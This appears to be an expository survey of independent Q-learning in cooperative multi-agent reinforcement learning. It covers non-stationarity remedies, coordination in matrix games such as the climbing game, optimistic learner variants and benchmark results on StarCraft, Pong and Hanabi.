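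The other method labels the experiences. If a network received its partners' policies as input, its task would be stationary again, but those policies are far too large for that. Foerster and colleagues pointed out that the network only has to distinguish the policies that occur in its buffer, and these follow one another in a single sequence. The training iteration and the exploration rate ε are enough to mark a place in that sequence. The researchers called this label a fingerprint and added it to each agent's observation. In the matching game, a learner with such a label could store separate values for A, 0.8 for early in training and 0.2 for later, and act on the later one.

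They tried both methods on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with three soldiers against three or five against five. Each soldier had its own agent, which observed only the area around that soldier and could move, attack a particular enemy, stop or do nothing. The game's built-in AI controlled the enemy and attacked constantly. The team's reward was the damage it inflicted, plus its remaining health at the end. To win, the agents had to position themselves well and concentrate their fire. Training lasted 2,500 episodes, and ε fell from 1 to 0.02 over the first 1,500. The researchers ran each battle with recurrent networks and with feedforward networks, which have no memory.

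Agents with an ordinary replay buffer did better than agents without one in both battles and with both kinds of network, even though old data can be a source of confusion. The researchers argue that without a buffer, the networks fit only the narrow range of situations that occur once exploration is low. When a random action then leads to a situation outside that range, the value estimates for it are out of date, and updates spread the errors.

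The fingerprint greatly improved the results for feedforward networks, while importance weights helped them only slightly. With recurrent networks, neither method helped in the smaller battle, and only the fingerprint helped in the larger one. Combining the two brought no further gain. Recurrent networks seem to need the fingerprint less because they can infer when in training a game was played from the way it unfolds. For example, teammates who move at random indicate early training. To check this, the researchers used a linear model to predict ε from a recurrent network's internal state halfway through an episode. The predictions were reasonably accurate even when the network had trained without the fingerprint.

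Amato points out that a buffer can also make training noisy and unstable if each agent draws its own random sample, because the agents then learn from different games. One remedy is for all agents to store their experiences by episode and step number, and then draw the same ones. They have to agree on a buffer size and a random seed, but they don't have to exchange data. This synchronizes the agents' updates but doesn't make the data any newer.

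### Newer data or fewer learners

Early multi-agent work often avoided learning from outdated experience by keeping only a short, recent replay buffer or none at all. The StarCraft results show that this can hurt performance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats the buffer's size and freshness as part of an algorithm's design rather than a matter of available memory. The choice also affects how well an agent later adapts to new partners.

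Running many copies of the game at once can make up for the missing buffer, because the parallel games supply the variety a buffer would otherwise provide. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) presents one such method, PQN, which learns from short stretches of play under the current policy and then discards them. This requires a fast simulator, which a team of real robots doesn't have. PQN's multi-agent version also adds up the agents' values as VDN does, so its results are not direct evidence about independent Q-learning. Fresh data would solve only part of the problem, because the partners keep changing from one batch to the next as they learn.

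Another approach is to let only one agent learn at a time. Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2023), in *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use an example in which this makes the difference between success and failure. Three agents each receive a noisy measurement of the same unknown number. Each multiplies its measurement by a factor K of its choice, and the team's estimate is the average of the three results. With the noise level in the example, the best factor for one agent, given those of the other two, is

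K₁ = 2 − ⅔(K₂ + K₃)

and the team does best if all three use 6/7, or about 0.857. Suppose they all start at 1. If all three switch to their best response at the same time, they move to 0.667, then 1.111, then 0.519, then 1.309, and the swings keep growing. Each agent corrects the team's whole error on its own, so together they overcorrect. If they take turns, the first moves to 0.667, the second to 0.889 and the third to 0.963. After another round they are at 0.765, 0.848 and 0.925, and they go on to converge at 0.857.

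Smaller steps also help. If all three agents move a fraction α of the way to their best response, their common distance from 0.857 is multiplied by 1 − 7α/3 at each step, so it shrinks for any α below 6/7. At α = 0.1, the agents converge without taking turns. Q-learning usually takes small steps too, which may partly explain why it often copes with partners who are learning. The comparison is loose, though, because Q-learning adjusts values gradually but can still switch actions all at once.

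Taking turns works in any shared-reward game in which agents can find their exact best responses. While one agent learns, the others' policies stay fixed, so the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Its own reward is also the team's, so its best response never lowers the team's reward. That reward can't rise forever, and when it stops rising, the team has reached an equilibrium. As *Best Possible Q-Learning* (2023) points out, this equilibrium is not necessarily the best one.

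Su and colleagues turned this idea into a practical algorithm that differs from independent Q-learning only in the order of two lines of code. They compared the two methods with equal numbers of games and updates. In a random game with 30 states and three agents, independent learners took about 2,000 steps to converge. Agents that took turns needed fewer than 100 and reached a better return, close to the best possible. In two tasks that required moving into formation, the independent learners were ahead at first but fell behind later. On an easy StarCraft map both methods won every battle, and on two harder maps the agents that took turns did better. The proof doesn't cover the versions with neural networks, because their buffers still contained experiences from earlier turns.

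The agents also have to agree on whose turn it is, and only one can learn at a time. Nekoei and colleagues tried a compromise in which one agent learns fast while the others learn slowly, and the fast role rotates. Over 12 tasks, this method averaged 0.404 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.363 for independent Q-learning. Part of this gain may come from tuning, since the new method has two learning rates and a switching period to adjust, while independent Q-learning has only one learning rate. With 50 tuning trials for each method, the new one did better on 7 of 10 tasks.

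These comparisons suggest that simultaneous learning does some harm, but they don't measure how much each learner's environment changes. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) tries to measure this. Agents had to reach a common goal on a square grid, and the experiments covered 19 combinations of grid size and crowding, with 50 seeds each. All agents shared one network and one replay buffer, and the network's input included each agent's number. The whole team often reached the goal on small, sparse grids, but success fell sharply towards zero as crowding increased. Yamaguchi attributes the failures largely to drift in the agents' transition probabilities, and estimates this drift from how much the errors in the value updates vary.

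The estimate is indirect, and crowding makes the task harder whether or not anyone is learning. The measurements also don't fit together well. The main results describe small, sparse grids as stable, but the appendix reports that errors vary more on small grids than on large ones. In a further test, Yamaguchi removed the agents' identifying numbers, so that all agents followed the same policy, and concluded that the drift had disappeared, but this removes only the difference between one agent's transition probabilities and the average over all agents. The shared policy still changes during training, and every agent's task changes with it.

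### A changing partner and an unfamiliar one

After training, the agents usually stop learning and exploring, and they no longer use their buffers. If one of them is then paired with a stranger whose policy is also fixed, Rᵢ and Tᵢ stay the same from game to game. Q-learning's assumption of a fixed environment, which failed during training, now holds, so the agent would face an ordinary single-agent problem if it resumed learning. Otherwise, it keeps acting on values it learned with its old partner.

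Agents can fail with unfamiliar partners even if training was perfectly smooth, for instance because they took turns learning. If one run of the matching game ends with both agents playing A and another with both playing B, each run has an SP score of 1, but pairing agents from different runs gives an XP score of 0. This happens even though nothing is changing and each agent learned to respond correctly to its training partner.

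The scores therefore help to tell the two problems apart. Agents that keep disrupting each other's learning and never settle play badly even with their training partners, so their SP score is low. If agents have settled but meet a partner with different habits, the SP score is high and the XP score is low. The Hanabi agents that played almost perfectly with their training partners but badly with agents from other training runs clearly had the second problem.

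Remedies for the changing environment may not help agents work with unfamiliar partners. Nekoei and colleagues, whose method is meant to make training more stable, note that agents trained by self-play can learn arbitrary policies that fail with new partners. A fingerprint doesn't help with an unfamiliar partner because it shows how far the network's own training run has progressed, and that partner was never part of the run.

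## How learners trained together settle on a joint strategy

In shared-reward games, independent learners usually stop disrupting one another after a while. A success makes both partners more likely to repeat what they did, so each becomes easier for the other to predict.

### One lucky match

Take the matching game again, with a reward of 1 if both agents choose A or both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Suppose all entries start at 0, α and ε are both 0.1, and the agents break ties at random. A possible start looks like this:

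| Game | Agent 1 plays | Agent 2 plays | Reward | Agent 1's entries for A and B | Agent 2's entries for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 2 | A | A | 1 | 0.1 and 0 | 0.1 and 0 |
| 3 | A | A | 1 | 0.19 and 0 | 0.19 and 0 |
| 4 | A | B | 0 | 0.171 and 0 | 0.19 and 0 |
| 5 | A | A | 1 | 0.254 and 0 | 0.271 and 0 |

The mismatch in game 1 changes nothing, because the entries are already 0. The agents keep choosing at random until they first match, which takes two games on average. Here they match on A in game 2. From then on, each plays A with probability 0.95, so they match on A in 0.95² ≈ 90% of games.

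In game 4, agent 2 explores, and agent 1's entry for A falls by a tenth. The entry is still above 0, so agent 1 still prefers A. Only a match on B could change that, which requires both agents to explore B in the same game. This happens once in 400 games.

Each entry moves towards the average reward for its action. Since the partner plays A with probability 0.95, the entry for A settles near 0.95 and the entry for B near 0.05. Starting from 0.1, the expected entry for A after k more plays of A is

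0.95 − 0.85 × 0.9ᵏ

which is 0.65 after ten plays and 0.91 after thirty. The entry for B takes much longer to reach its final value, because each agent plays B only about once in 20 games. Once the entries are at 0.95 and 0.05, an agent that keeps playing A would need 28 mismatches in a row before it preferred B, and each mismatch has a probability of only 0.05. If ε then falls to zero, the values approach 1 and 0 and the agents match every time.

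With other starting values, the agents can take longer to coordinate. If all entries start at 0.5 and the first game is a mismatch, each agent lowers its entry for the action it played. Both then prefer their other action and will probably mismatch again. After the second mismatch, all entries are 0.45, and the agents choose at random again until a match leads both to prefer the same action.

Claus and Boutilier saw the same thing in their version of the game, in which a match pays 10. Pairs coordinated quickly and reached each of the two equilibria in about half of the runs, so agents from different runs can end up with incompatible choices. To coordinate, the agents have to act on what they have learned while they are still learning. If both explored completely at random throughout, each agent's entries for the two actions would end up nearly equal. Small leftover differences would then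 decide which action each agent preferred, and the two agents might prefer different actions.

### How randomness can prevent agreement

Except when exploring, an ε-greedy agent chooses the action with the highest estimated value, however small the difference. Under Boltzmann exploration, the size of the difference also affects how often the agent chooses each action, so a weak preference may die out instead of growing.

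Let x be the probability that the partner plays A minus the probability that it plays B. In the matching game with a reward of 1, the learner's entries for A and B then settle at values that differ by x. The Boltzmann formula turns this difference into a preference of

tanh(x/2τ)

for the learner, on the same scale from −1 to 1. For small x, this is roughly x/2τ. At a temperature τ of 1, a preference of 0.1 in one agent leads to a preference of about 0.05 in the other, which leads to 0.025 in the first, and so on towards zero. At τ = 0.25, a preference of 0.1 leads to about 0.2, then to nearly 0.4, and it keeps growing until both agents play A about 98% of the time.

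When the temperature τ is 0.5 or higher, the only resting point is for both agents to choose at random. Below 0.5 there are three resting points: both agents mostly play A, both mostly play B, or both choose at random. The random one is unstable, because even a slight preference for one action moves the agents away from it. The threshold rises in proportion to the reward, so it is 5 in Claus and Boutilier's game. If the temperature starts high and falls slowly, the agents at first behave almost randomly, and chance fluctuations when the temperature is near the threshold determine which action they settle on. An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in policy-gradient training, can delay the agents' commitment in a similar way.

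### What researchers have proved

Claus and Boutilier stated a theorem for agents that play the same one-step game over and over for a shared reward. It has four conditions:

- The learning rates add up to infinity and their squares to a finite number, as for a single agent.
- Each agent tries each of its actions infinitely often.
- Each agent always has some chance of choosing each action.
- The probability that an agent takes an action other than its current best falls to zero.

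A single agent doesn't need the last condition, because it can learn the right values while acting at random. With several learners, exploration has to fade so that each can respond to what the others will actually do. Under these conditions, the probability that the agents play an equilibrium approaches 1.

The researchers supported this with an informal argument. If the agents are not at an equilibrium, at least one can gain by switching, and it will eventually learn this during a stretch in which the others aren't exploring. Once they are at an equilibrium, they leave it only after many exploratory moves close together, which become less and less likely over time. The researchers also warned that the guarantee may have little practical value in complicated games, because exploration and learning rates may have fallen so low by the time an agent needs to switch that switching takes a very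 long time.

*Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) reports a proof for Boltzmann Q-learning at a fixed temperature. The proof covers two players in a repeated one-step game, with either a shared reward or directly opposed rewards. At the time, it was not known whether it extended to more players.

For games with several states, they changed the algorithm to learn in long phases. During each phase, every agent keeps the same basic policy and only occasionally tries something else, so each faces a nearly fixed environment and can estimate Q-values accurately. At the end of the phase, an agent keeps its policy if these values show it is close to the best. Otherwise, it keeps the policy with probability λ and switches to a randomly chosen near-best policy with probability 1 − λ.

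This reluctance to switch lets the agents coordinate without agreeing on who should switch. Suppose one agent plays A and the other B in the matching game. By the end of the phase, each has learned that its other action would be better, but if both switched, they would mismatch again. With λ = 0.5, exactly one of them switches half of the time. They then match, and neither has a reason to switch.

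Their theorem applies to weakly acyclic games, in which agents starting from any joint policy can reach an equilibrium by switching one at a time to a best response that improves the switching agent's result. All shared-reward games with finitely many states and actions are weakly acyclic. The agents must see the full state and be able to get from any state to any other, and their exploration rate must be above zero but below a limit that depends on the game. If the phases are long enough, the joint policy in late phases is almost certain to be an equilibrium. If the phases also grow quickly enough, the agents settle permanently on one equilibrium with probability 1.

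Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, removed the upper limit on exploration. Their agents also learn in phases, but they take into account that they will go on exploring. In place of the highest next value, the target uses the average over what the agent will actually do:

r + γ Σ π(a' | s') Q(s', a')

Here π is the agent's own ε-greedy policy, and the sum runs over its possible next actions. At the end of each phase, the agent also moves only part of the way from its old values to the new ones. In weakly acyclic games with long enough phases, these agents almost certainly reach an ε-greedy equilibrium for any ε between 0 and 1, where no agent can gain by changing its preferred actions while everyone continues to explore.

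Martucci and colleagues also found that the size of this partial step, which a programmer might choose for stability, can change which equilibrium the agents reach. They showed this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains in the short run by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. Smaller steps made lasting cooperation more or less likely, depending on the rewards.

Martucci and colleagues cite two other recent results that relax different assumptions. One is a 2025 analysis of phase-based learners whose phases don't line up. The other is a 2026 proof by Askenazi-Golan and colleagues that Q-learning in repeated games converges locally to certain equilibria, meaning from nearby starting points. The size of these starting regions is still an open problem.

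These results don't guarantee anything for ordinary IQL in a Dec-POMDP, where the agents don't see the full state and don't hold their policies fixed for phases. Amato knows of no multi-agent learning method that provably reaches the best joint policy under partial observability. Even when agents observe the full state, they may reach a poor equilibrium. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) points out that the earlier phase-based algorithms do not guarantee the best result for the team.

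### When learners chase each other

Agents with opposed interests can keep changing their strategies forever. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two actions match and the other wins if they differ. If both start with A, the second player learns to play B, the first follows to B, the second goes back to A, and the first follows again, which returns them to where they started. In a shared-reward game, one agent's switch that improves its own reward also improves the other's, so a series of such switches can't lead back to the starting point.

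*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares the way Q-learning cycles in matching pennies to the way populations cycle in rock-paper-scissors. This cycling is consistent with the proof for Boltzmann exploration. At a fixed temperature, two Boltzmann players in matching pennies can settle into choosing at random. An ε-greedy player can't settle there because it favours one action unless its Q-values are exactly tied.

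Boltzmann exploration doesn't always make learners converge. Arslan and Yüksel cite lasting oscillations in Shapley's game, a classic example in which each player has three actions and the players' interests partly conflict. In a larger game with separate rewards, a grid game by Hu and Wellman that the economics survey cites, independent Q-learning converged in only 20% of trials. Nash-Q converged in all of them, but its agents learn values for joint actions and compute an equilibrium at every step.

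### The climbing game

Two agents with a shared reward can settle and still do badly. Claus and Boutilier showed this with the climbing game, in which each agent has three actions and both receive the reward in the corresponding cell:

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1 plays c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

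The best result is 11, when both play a. This is an equilibrium, and so is b with b, which pays 7.

At the start of training, each agent faces a partner that acts almost at random. Agent 1's averages are then

- a: (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33
- b: (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.67
- c: (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.67

Agent 2's averages are −6.33 for a, −7.67 for b and 3.67 for c. Both agents therefore prefer c, the only action that can't lead to −30, so they start by earning 5.

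Now that agent 2 mostly plays c, agent 1 could get 6 by playing b. But agent 2 still explores, and if it happens to play a when agent 1 plays b, the team loses 30. At an exploration rate of ε, agent 1's averages are

- b: 6 − 11.67ε
- c: 5 − 3.33ε

so b is better only if ε is below 0.12. Once exploration has fallen that far, agent 1 switches to b and the team earns 6. Agent 2 can then get 7 by switching to b as well, but agent 1's exploration makes this risky. Agent 2's averages are 7 − 14.67ε for b and 6 − 2.33ε for c, so it switches only when ε is below about 0.08.

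With ε fixed at 0.1, the agents would stop at 6. This is an ε-greedy equilibrium, although agent 2 would gain by switching to b if exploration ended. The example shows why Arslan and Yüksel's theorem needs a limit on exploration. When exploration fades out, the agents can climb from 5 to 6 and then to 7, which is the path Claus and Boutilier observed.

The climb ends there because an agent that tries a while its partner plays b gets −30. If agent 2 played only a and b, it would have to play a more than 73% of the time for a to be agent 1's best choice. Yet playing a together would be very stable once reached, since it remains an equilibrium as long as ε is below about 0.52. The agents don't reach it because they form their first preferences while their partners are still acting at random.

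Noisy learners also tend to prefer safe choices in games with separate rewards. Suppose two hunters each get 4 if both hunt a stag, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and anyone who hunts hares gets 3. With a partner who chooses at random, hunting the stag earns 2 on average and hunting hares earns 3. Both hunting hares is the risk-dominant equilibrium, the safer one for a player who is unsure of the other. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, counts noisy learners' selection of the risk-dominant equilibrium over the one with the highest payoffs among the failures of independent learning.

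### Five obstacles to coordination

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, list five reasons why independent learners with a shared reward may fail to coordinate:

- Several joint strategies may be equally good but incompatible, such as A with A and B with B in the matching game.
- The other agents' learning changes each agent's environment.
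- Rewards or transitions may be random, and an agent can't easily tell this randomness from changes in its partners' behaviour.
- The agents' exploration disturbs one another's learning. If five agents each explore 10% of the time, at least one of them explores in 41% of all steps.
- Penalties for failed coordination can hide a good equilibrium. The researchers call such an equilibrium shadowed.

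The researchers tested ordinary independent Q-learning and several variants on games that combine these problems. In the climbing game, ordinary Q-learning found the best joint action in only 16% of 500 runs, even though they had tuned its exploration.

They also used Claus and Boutilier's penalty game. In one version, the agents receive 10 if both choose a or both choose c, 2 if both choose b, and −100 if one chooses a and the other c. All other combinations give 0. Against a random partner, a and c are worth −30 on average and b is worth 0.67, so b looks best at first. After tuning, ordinary Q-learning still reached one of the two best outcomes in 97% of runs.

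That success depended heavily on how quickly exploration declined. In one comparison, the researchers used Boltzmann exploration with a starting temperature of 5,000, multiplied the temperature by a constant after each game, and stopped after 3,000 games:

| Factor per game | Runs that reached a best outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 61.7% |
| 0.995 | 84% |
| 0.997 | 96.6% |
| 0.998 | 73.4% |

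With a decay factor of 0.9, the temperature fell below 1 after 81 games, so the agents settled on a strategy far too early. With 0.998, it was still about 12 at the end, which is high for a game whose best reward is 10. The right schedule differs from game to game, and in these experiments the researchers had to find it by trial and error.

### Learners that discount bad results

In the climbing game, the low averages for a come from games in which the partner played something else. An agent could therefore ignore bad results, on the assumption that its partner will eventually learn to do its part. Distributed, hysteretic and lenient Q-learning do this to different degrees. Amato writes their rules for action-observation histories, using the usual error

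δ = r + γ max Qᵢ(hᵢ', aᵢ') − Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ)

which is positive when a result is better than expected.

Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller introduced in 2000, ignores every bad surprise:

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ← max{Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), r + γ max Qᵢ(hᵢ', aᵢ')}

The entries start at the lowest possible reward and can only go up. In the climbing game, each entry ends up at the highest reward its action has earned. Agent 1's entries reach 11 for a, 7 for b and 5 for c, and agent 2's reach 11, 7 and 6, so both agents choose a.

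In the matching game, this rule alone would not be enough, because after one match on A and one on B, both entries would be 1 and the rule wouldn't determine which action to choose. The method therefore also stores each agent's current action and changes it only when another action has a strictly higher entry. If the first match is on A, both agents store A. A later match on B makes the entries equal but doesn't change the stored action. This keeps the partners on the same action, although which action that is depends on which match came first.

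Distributed Q-learning provably finds the best joint policy in shared-reward games where agents observe the full state and both rewards and transitions are deterministic. In tests by Matignon and colleagues, it succeeded in every run of the basic climbing and penalty games.

Hysteretic Q-learning still learns from bad surprises, but more slowly. It uses two learning rates, with α larger than β:

- If δ is positive, Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) + αδ
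- Otherwise, Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) + βδ

If β equals α, this is ordinary Q-learning. If β is 0 and α is 1, the values follow the same rule as in distributed Q-learning. For rates in between, an entry settles where the expected increases and decreases balance. For agent 1 in the climbing game, with a partner that chooses at random, the methods lead to these values:

| Action | Q-learning | Hysteretic, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.01 | Distributed |
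|---|---|---|---|
| a | −6.33 | 6.67 | 11 |
| b | −5.67 | 4.76 | 7 |
| c | 1.67 | 4.17 | 5 |

The hysteretic learner ranks action a first even while its partner acts at random. Agent 2 does the same, with hysteretic values of 6.67, 3.33 and 5.42. Hysteretic learners found the best joint action in all of the researchers' runs of this game.

Lenient Q-learning changes the degree of optimism over time. The agent keeps a temperature T(hᵢ, aᵢ) for each history and action, and always learns from good surprises. It ignores a bad one with probability

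1 − exp(−K T(hᵢ, aᵢ))

where K is a constant. After each update, the method multiplies the temperature by a number slightly below 1. With K = 1 and a starting temperature of 2, the agent ignores 86% of bad surprises at first. If the factor is 0.99, it ignores only 9% after 300 updates of that entry. The agent is thus forgiving while its partners are exploring, and later learns realistic averages. The drawback is that it has to store a temperature for every entry, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. The programmer also has to make the decline of leniency fit the decline of exploration.

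### Why optimism fails when rewards are random

A bad result may come from chance rather than from a partner. The Mars rover had no partner, but an optimistic learner in its place would still choose the wrong route. The steep slope is an even gamble between +10 and −10, and Distributed Q-learning would value it at 10 after the first success and never lower that value. It would value the long way as a trip without mishaps, at −1 − 0.95 + 0.95² × 10 = 7.1 when γ is 0.95. The learner would therefore take the slope every time, although the slope is worth 0 on average and the long way is worth 4.1.

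The same happens in a version of the climbing game where b with b gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, so a with a remains the best joint action. But the distributed learners' entries for b rise to 14, above the 11 for a. They found the best joint action in only 7% of the runs by Matignon and colleagues.

Hysteretic learners succeeded in 82% of runs. They too can overrate b, because if both agents keep playing it with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01, their entries for b settle around 12.7, which is also above 11. In a harder version, where all nine joint actions have random rewards, they failed in every run.

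A method called recursive FMQ, short for frequency maximum Q-value, adjusts its optimism to the game. For each action it keeps the average reward Q, the highest reward so far Q_max, and an estimate F of how often the action earns that highest reward. It then rates the action at

(1 − F) × Q + F × Q_max

If both agents keep playing b in the version with 14 or 0, F is about 0.5 and the rating is about 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 14 = 10.5. If both keep playing a, F is 1 and the rating is 11. The gap is small, but the method found the best joint action in all runs of this version, and in 58% of runs when all rewards were random. The method only works for one-step games.

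Penalties and random rewards cause the same problems in games with several steps. In one of the researchers' tests, agent 1 first chose between a safe branch worth 7 and a branch where both agents then had to pick the same action to earn more than 7. Without a penalty for mismatched actions, ordinary Q-learning always learned to take the better branch. With a penalty of 100, it did so in 6% of runs, while distributed and hysteretic learners still succeeded every time. When the safe branch instead gave 14 or 0 at random, distributed learners always chose it, with or without the penalty. With the penalty, hysteretic learners found the better branch in 39% of runs and ordinary learners in 12%.

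Optimistic agents also keep incurring the penalties they ignore. In another test, two predators had to catch a randomly moving prey on a grid, and lost 50 points if they collided or if one attacked without the other's support. Hysteretic learners ended up making around 40 captures per 1,000 steps and distributed learners around 25, both better than ordinary Q-learning. But over the last 1,000 trials, the distributed learners incurred 6,109 penalties, compared with 3,333 for the hysteretic learners and 2,325 for the ordinary ones.

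Amato describes another approach for neural networks, likelihood Q-learning, in which the agent learns the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only their average. The agent uses this distribution to judge how likely each new experience is and makes larger updates for likely ones, so a teammate's rare exploratory moves have less effect. But an unlikely result can also be a lucky discovery that the agent should learn from, such as the first time both agents choose action a in the climbing game. The agent can therefore also use the distribution to favour actions that might give a very high return, which restores some of the optimism.

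## How well it performs with its training partners

The theorems about independent learners don't cover neural networks in large games, so the evidence that IQL works there comes from experiments. In almost all of these, agents played with the partners they had trained with. Their scores in shared-reward games are therefore SP scores, which don't measure how well the agents would do with other partners.

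### Keeping the ball in play

One early test of IQL with deep networks used the video game Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues gave each paddle its own DQN, which received only the screen images and a reward. In ordinary Pong, a player who gets the ball past the other receives a reward of 1, and the other receives -1. In the cooperative version, both received -1 whenever the ball went out, so they did best by keeping it in play.

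Each pair trained for 12.5 million steps and then played ten test games. Competitive agents hit the ball about 7 times per point, and cooperative agents about 655 times. The cooperative agents sometimes kept rallies going by moving to the top edge of the screen and passing the ball straight across. At the edge, a random exploratory move can push a paddle in only one direction, and the agent corrected it on the next step. They also learned not to serve, because a rally could only end in a loss. They took about 390 frames to restart the game, roughly as long as random exploration takes.

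The number of hits varied widely, with a spread of 543 around the average of 655, because the agents did not reach the stable rally every time. The ten games came from agents that had already trained, so the results don't show how often a new training run would produce the strategy.

Cooperation depended strongly on the rewards. The agents still averaged about 410 hits when the player who scored lost 0.75 instead of 1, but only 6 when that player lost 0.5. An endless rally would still have been best for both, but each agent now had more to gain from making the other miss.

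In the journal version, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) also tested competitive agents against unfamiliar opponents. An agent trained against another learner beat one trained against the game's built-in player by an average score of 21 to 2. But competitive Pong doesn't require the players to agree on anything, so this result doesn't show that cooperative agents can handle unfamiliar partners.

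### Nine methods on 25 tasks

The 2021 version of *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, by Papoudakis and colleagues, gives a broader picture. It compares nine methods on 25 shared-reward tasks, with five seeds for each. Besides IQL and VDN, the methods include:

- QMIX, which combines the agents' values through a learned network instead of adding them up. Raising one agent's value can never lower the team's value.
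- Independent PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Its clipping rule removes the incentive to change a probability too much in one update.
- MAPPO, a version of PPO whose training also uses a central estimate of how well the team is doing.

The tasks include small StarCraft battles and three simpler settings. In the foraging tasks, agents collect food on a grid, and some items need several agents to lift them at once. A team that collects everything scores 1. In the warehouse tasks, robots that see only the nine cells around them receive a reward of 1 for each shelf they deliver. In the speaker-listener task, one agent knows which of three landmarks is the goal and has to tell the other, and the score falls with the listener's distance from it. These are some of the average scores with a network shared by all agents:

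| Task | IQL | VDN | QMIX | Independent PPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 8×8 grid, both agents must lift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Foraging, 15×15 grid, three agents, five items | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| StarCraft, three units against five | 21.15 | 19.03 | 16.04 | 19.36 | 18.17 |
| StarCraft, team of ten mixed units | 13.69 | 18.49 | 18.40 | 11.37 | 17.78 |
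| Speaker and listener | −18.36 | −15.95 | −11.56 | −13.10 | −10.68 |
| Smallest warehouse, two and four robots | 0.28 to 0.72 | 0.12 to 0.80 | 0.14 to 0.30 | 20.22 to 31.82 | 21.16 to 49.42 |

The warehouse row lists the scores for teams of two and four robots, in that order, both in the smallest warehouse.

IQL had the highest average of all nine methods in the battle of three units against five. VDN is the closest comparison, because it had the same amount of experience and differs mainly in adding up the agents' values. Across the 25 tasks, IQL's average was higher than VDN's in 8, lower in 10 and equal in 7. Many of these differences were small, but VDN was clearly ahead in several StarCraft battles.

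Comparisons with the two PPO methods are less even. PPO doesn't reuse old experience, so Papoudakis and colleagues gave it ten times as many steps, for example 40 million instead of 4 million in the warehouse. They attribute part of IQL's weakness to its replay buffer, which contains outdated behaviour by other agents. That may be right, but IQL also had less experience, so their scores can't show how much of the weakness comes from the buffer.

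### A success that belongs to PPO

Independent learning has also done well on harder StarCraft battles, but with PPO instead of Q-learning. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* that independent PPO beat QMIX on three difficult maps. It also did better than IQL and was generally more stable.

Without clipping, independent agents did poorly on all six maps in this part of the study, and lowering the learning rate didn't make up for it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that clipping protects learners from some effects of their partners' changing behaviour. Ordinary Q-learning has no such limit on changes in behaviour. The fingerprints and importance weights tested in StarCraft address a different part of the problem, the old games in the buffer.

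### Self-play in Hanabi

Hanabi is a harder test of coordination, because players have to learn what their partners' hints mean. In 2019, *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compared IQL with VDN and the new method, SAD. All three used recurrent networks and parameter sharing. These are the average scores over 13 training runs, with the share of perfect games in brackets:

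| Players | IQL | VDN | SAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.77 (44%) | 23.83 (45%) | 23.87 (48%) |
| 3 | 23.02 (26%) | 23.71 (41%) | 23.69 (41%) |
| 4 | 21.99 (10%) | 23.03 (24%) | 23.27 (29%) |
| 5 | 20.60 (2%) | 21.18 (2%) | 22.06 (7%) |

With two players, IQL was only 0.06 points behind VDN, and its best run averaged 23.97, compared with 23.96 for VDN's best. The highest two-player average in the study was 24.08, from a SAD agent that also learned to predict hidden information. With three or four players, IQL fell further behind and had far fewer perfect games.

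SAD addresses a problem that exploration causes for communication. Suppose a player has ten possible actions, explores with ε = 0.1, and would deliberately give a certain hint in only 1% of situations. In those situations it gives the hint with probability 0.91, and in all others with probability 0.01. When the partner sees the hint, the chance that it was deliberate is

0.01 × 0.91 / (0.01 × 0.91 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 48%

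So more than half of these hints are accidents, and the partner has little reason to rely on them. During training, SAD therefore shows each agent both the action its partner took and the action the partner would have taken without exploring. After training, the agents no longer explore, so the two actions are the same and they don't need the extra information.

The researchers also tried this idea in a small game where the first player can use its action to reveal a private card to the second. Players can get 8 points without communicating and 10 if they communicate perfectly. Tabular IQL averaged about 9.5 points over 100 seeds, and this rose to 9.97 when each agent could also see its partner's intended action.

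### Which tasks suit independent learners

IQL does well when agents can contribute without coordinating closely. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, by Lee and colleagues, covered four games in 2021 and seven in its 2022 journal version, with five seeds and no tuning. In a shared-reward version of Space Invaders, two players shoot at aliens and can move past each other. Independent DQN agents scored 15.7, QMIX scored 12.5 and MAPPO scored 22.5.

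Frequent rewards help too. On small foraging grids, agents often find food by chance and can learn from it. In the warehouse, a robot has to find a requested shelf, pick it up and carry it to the right place before it receives any reward. It then has to put the shelf back before it can collect another. After 4 million steps, IQL had barely learned to deliver shelves.

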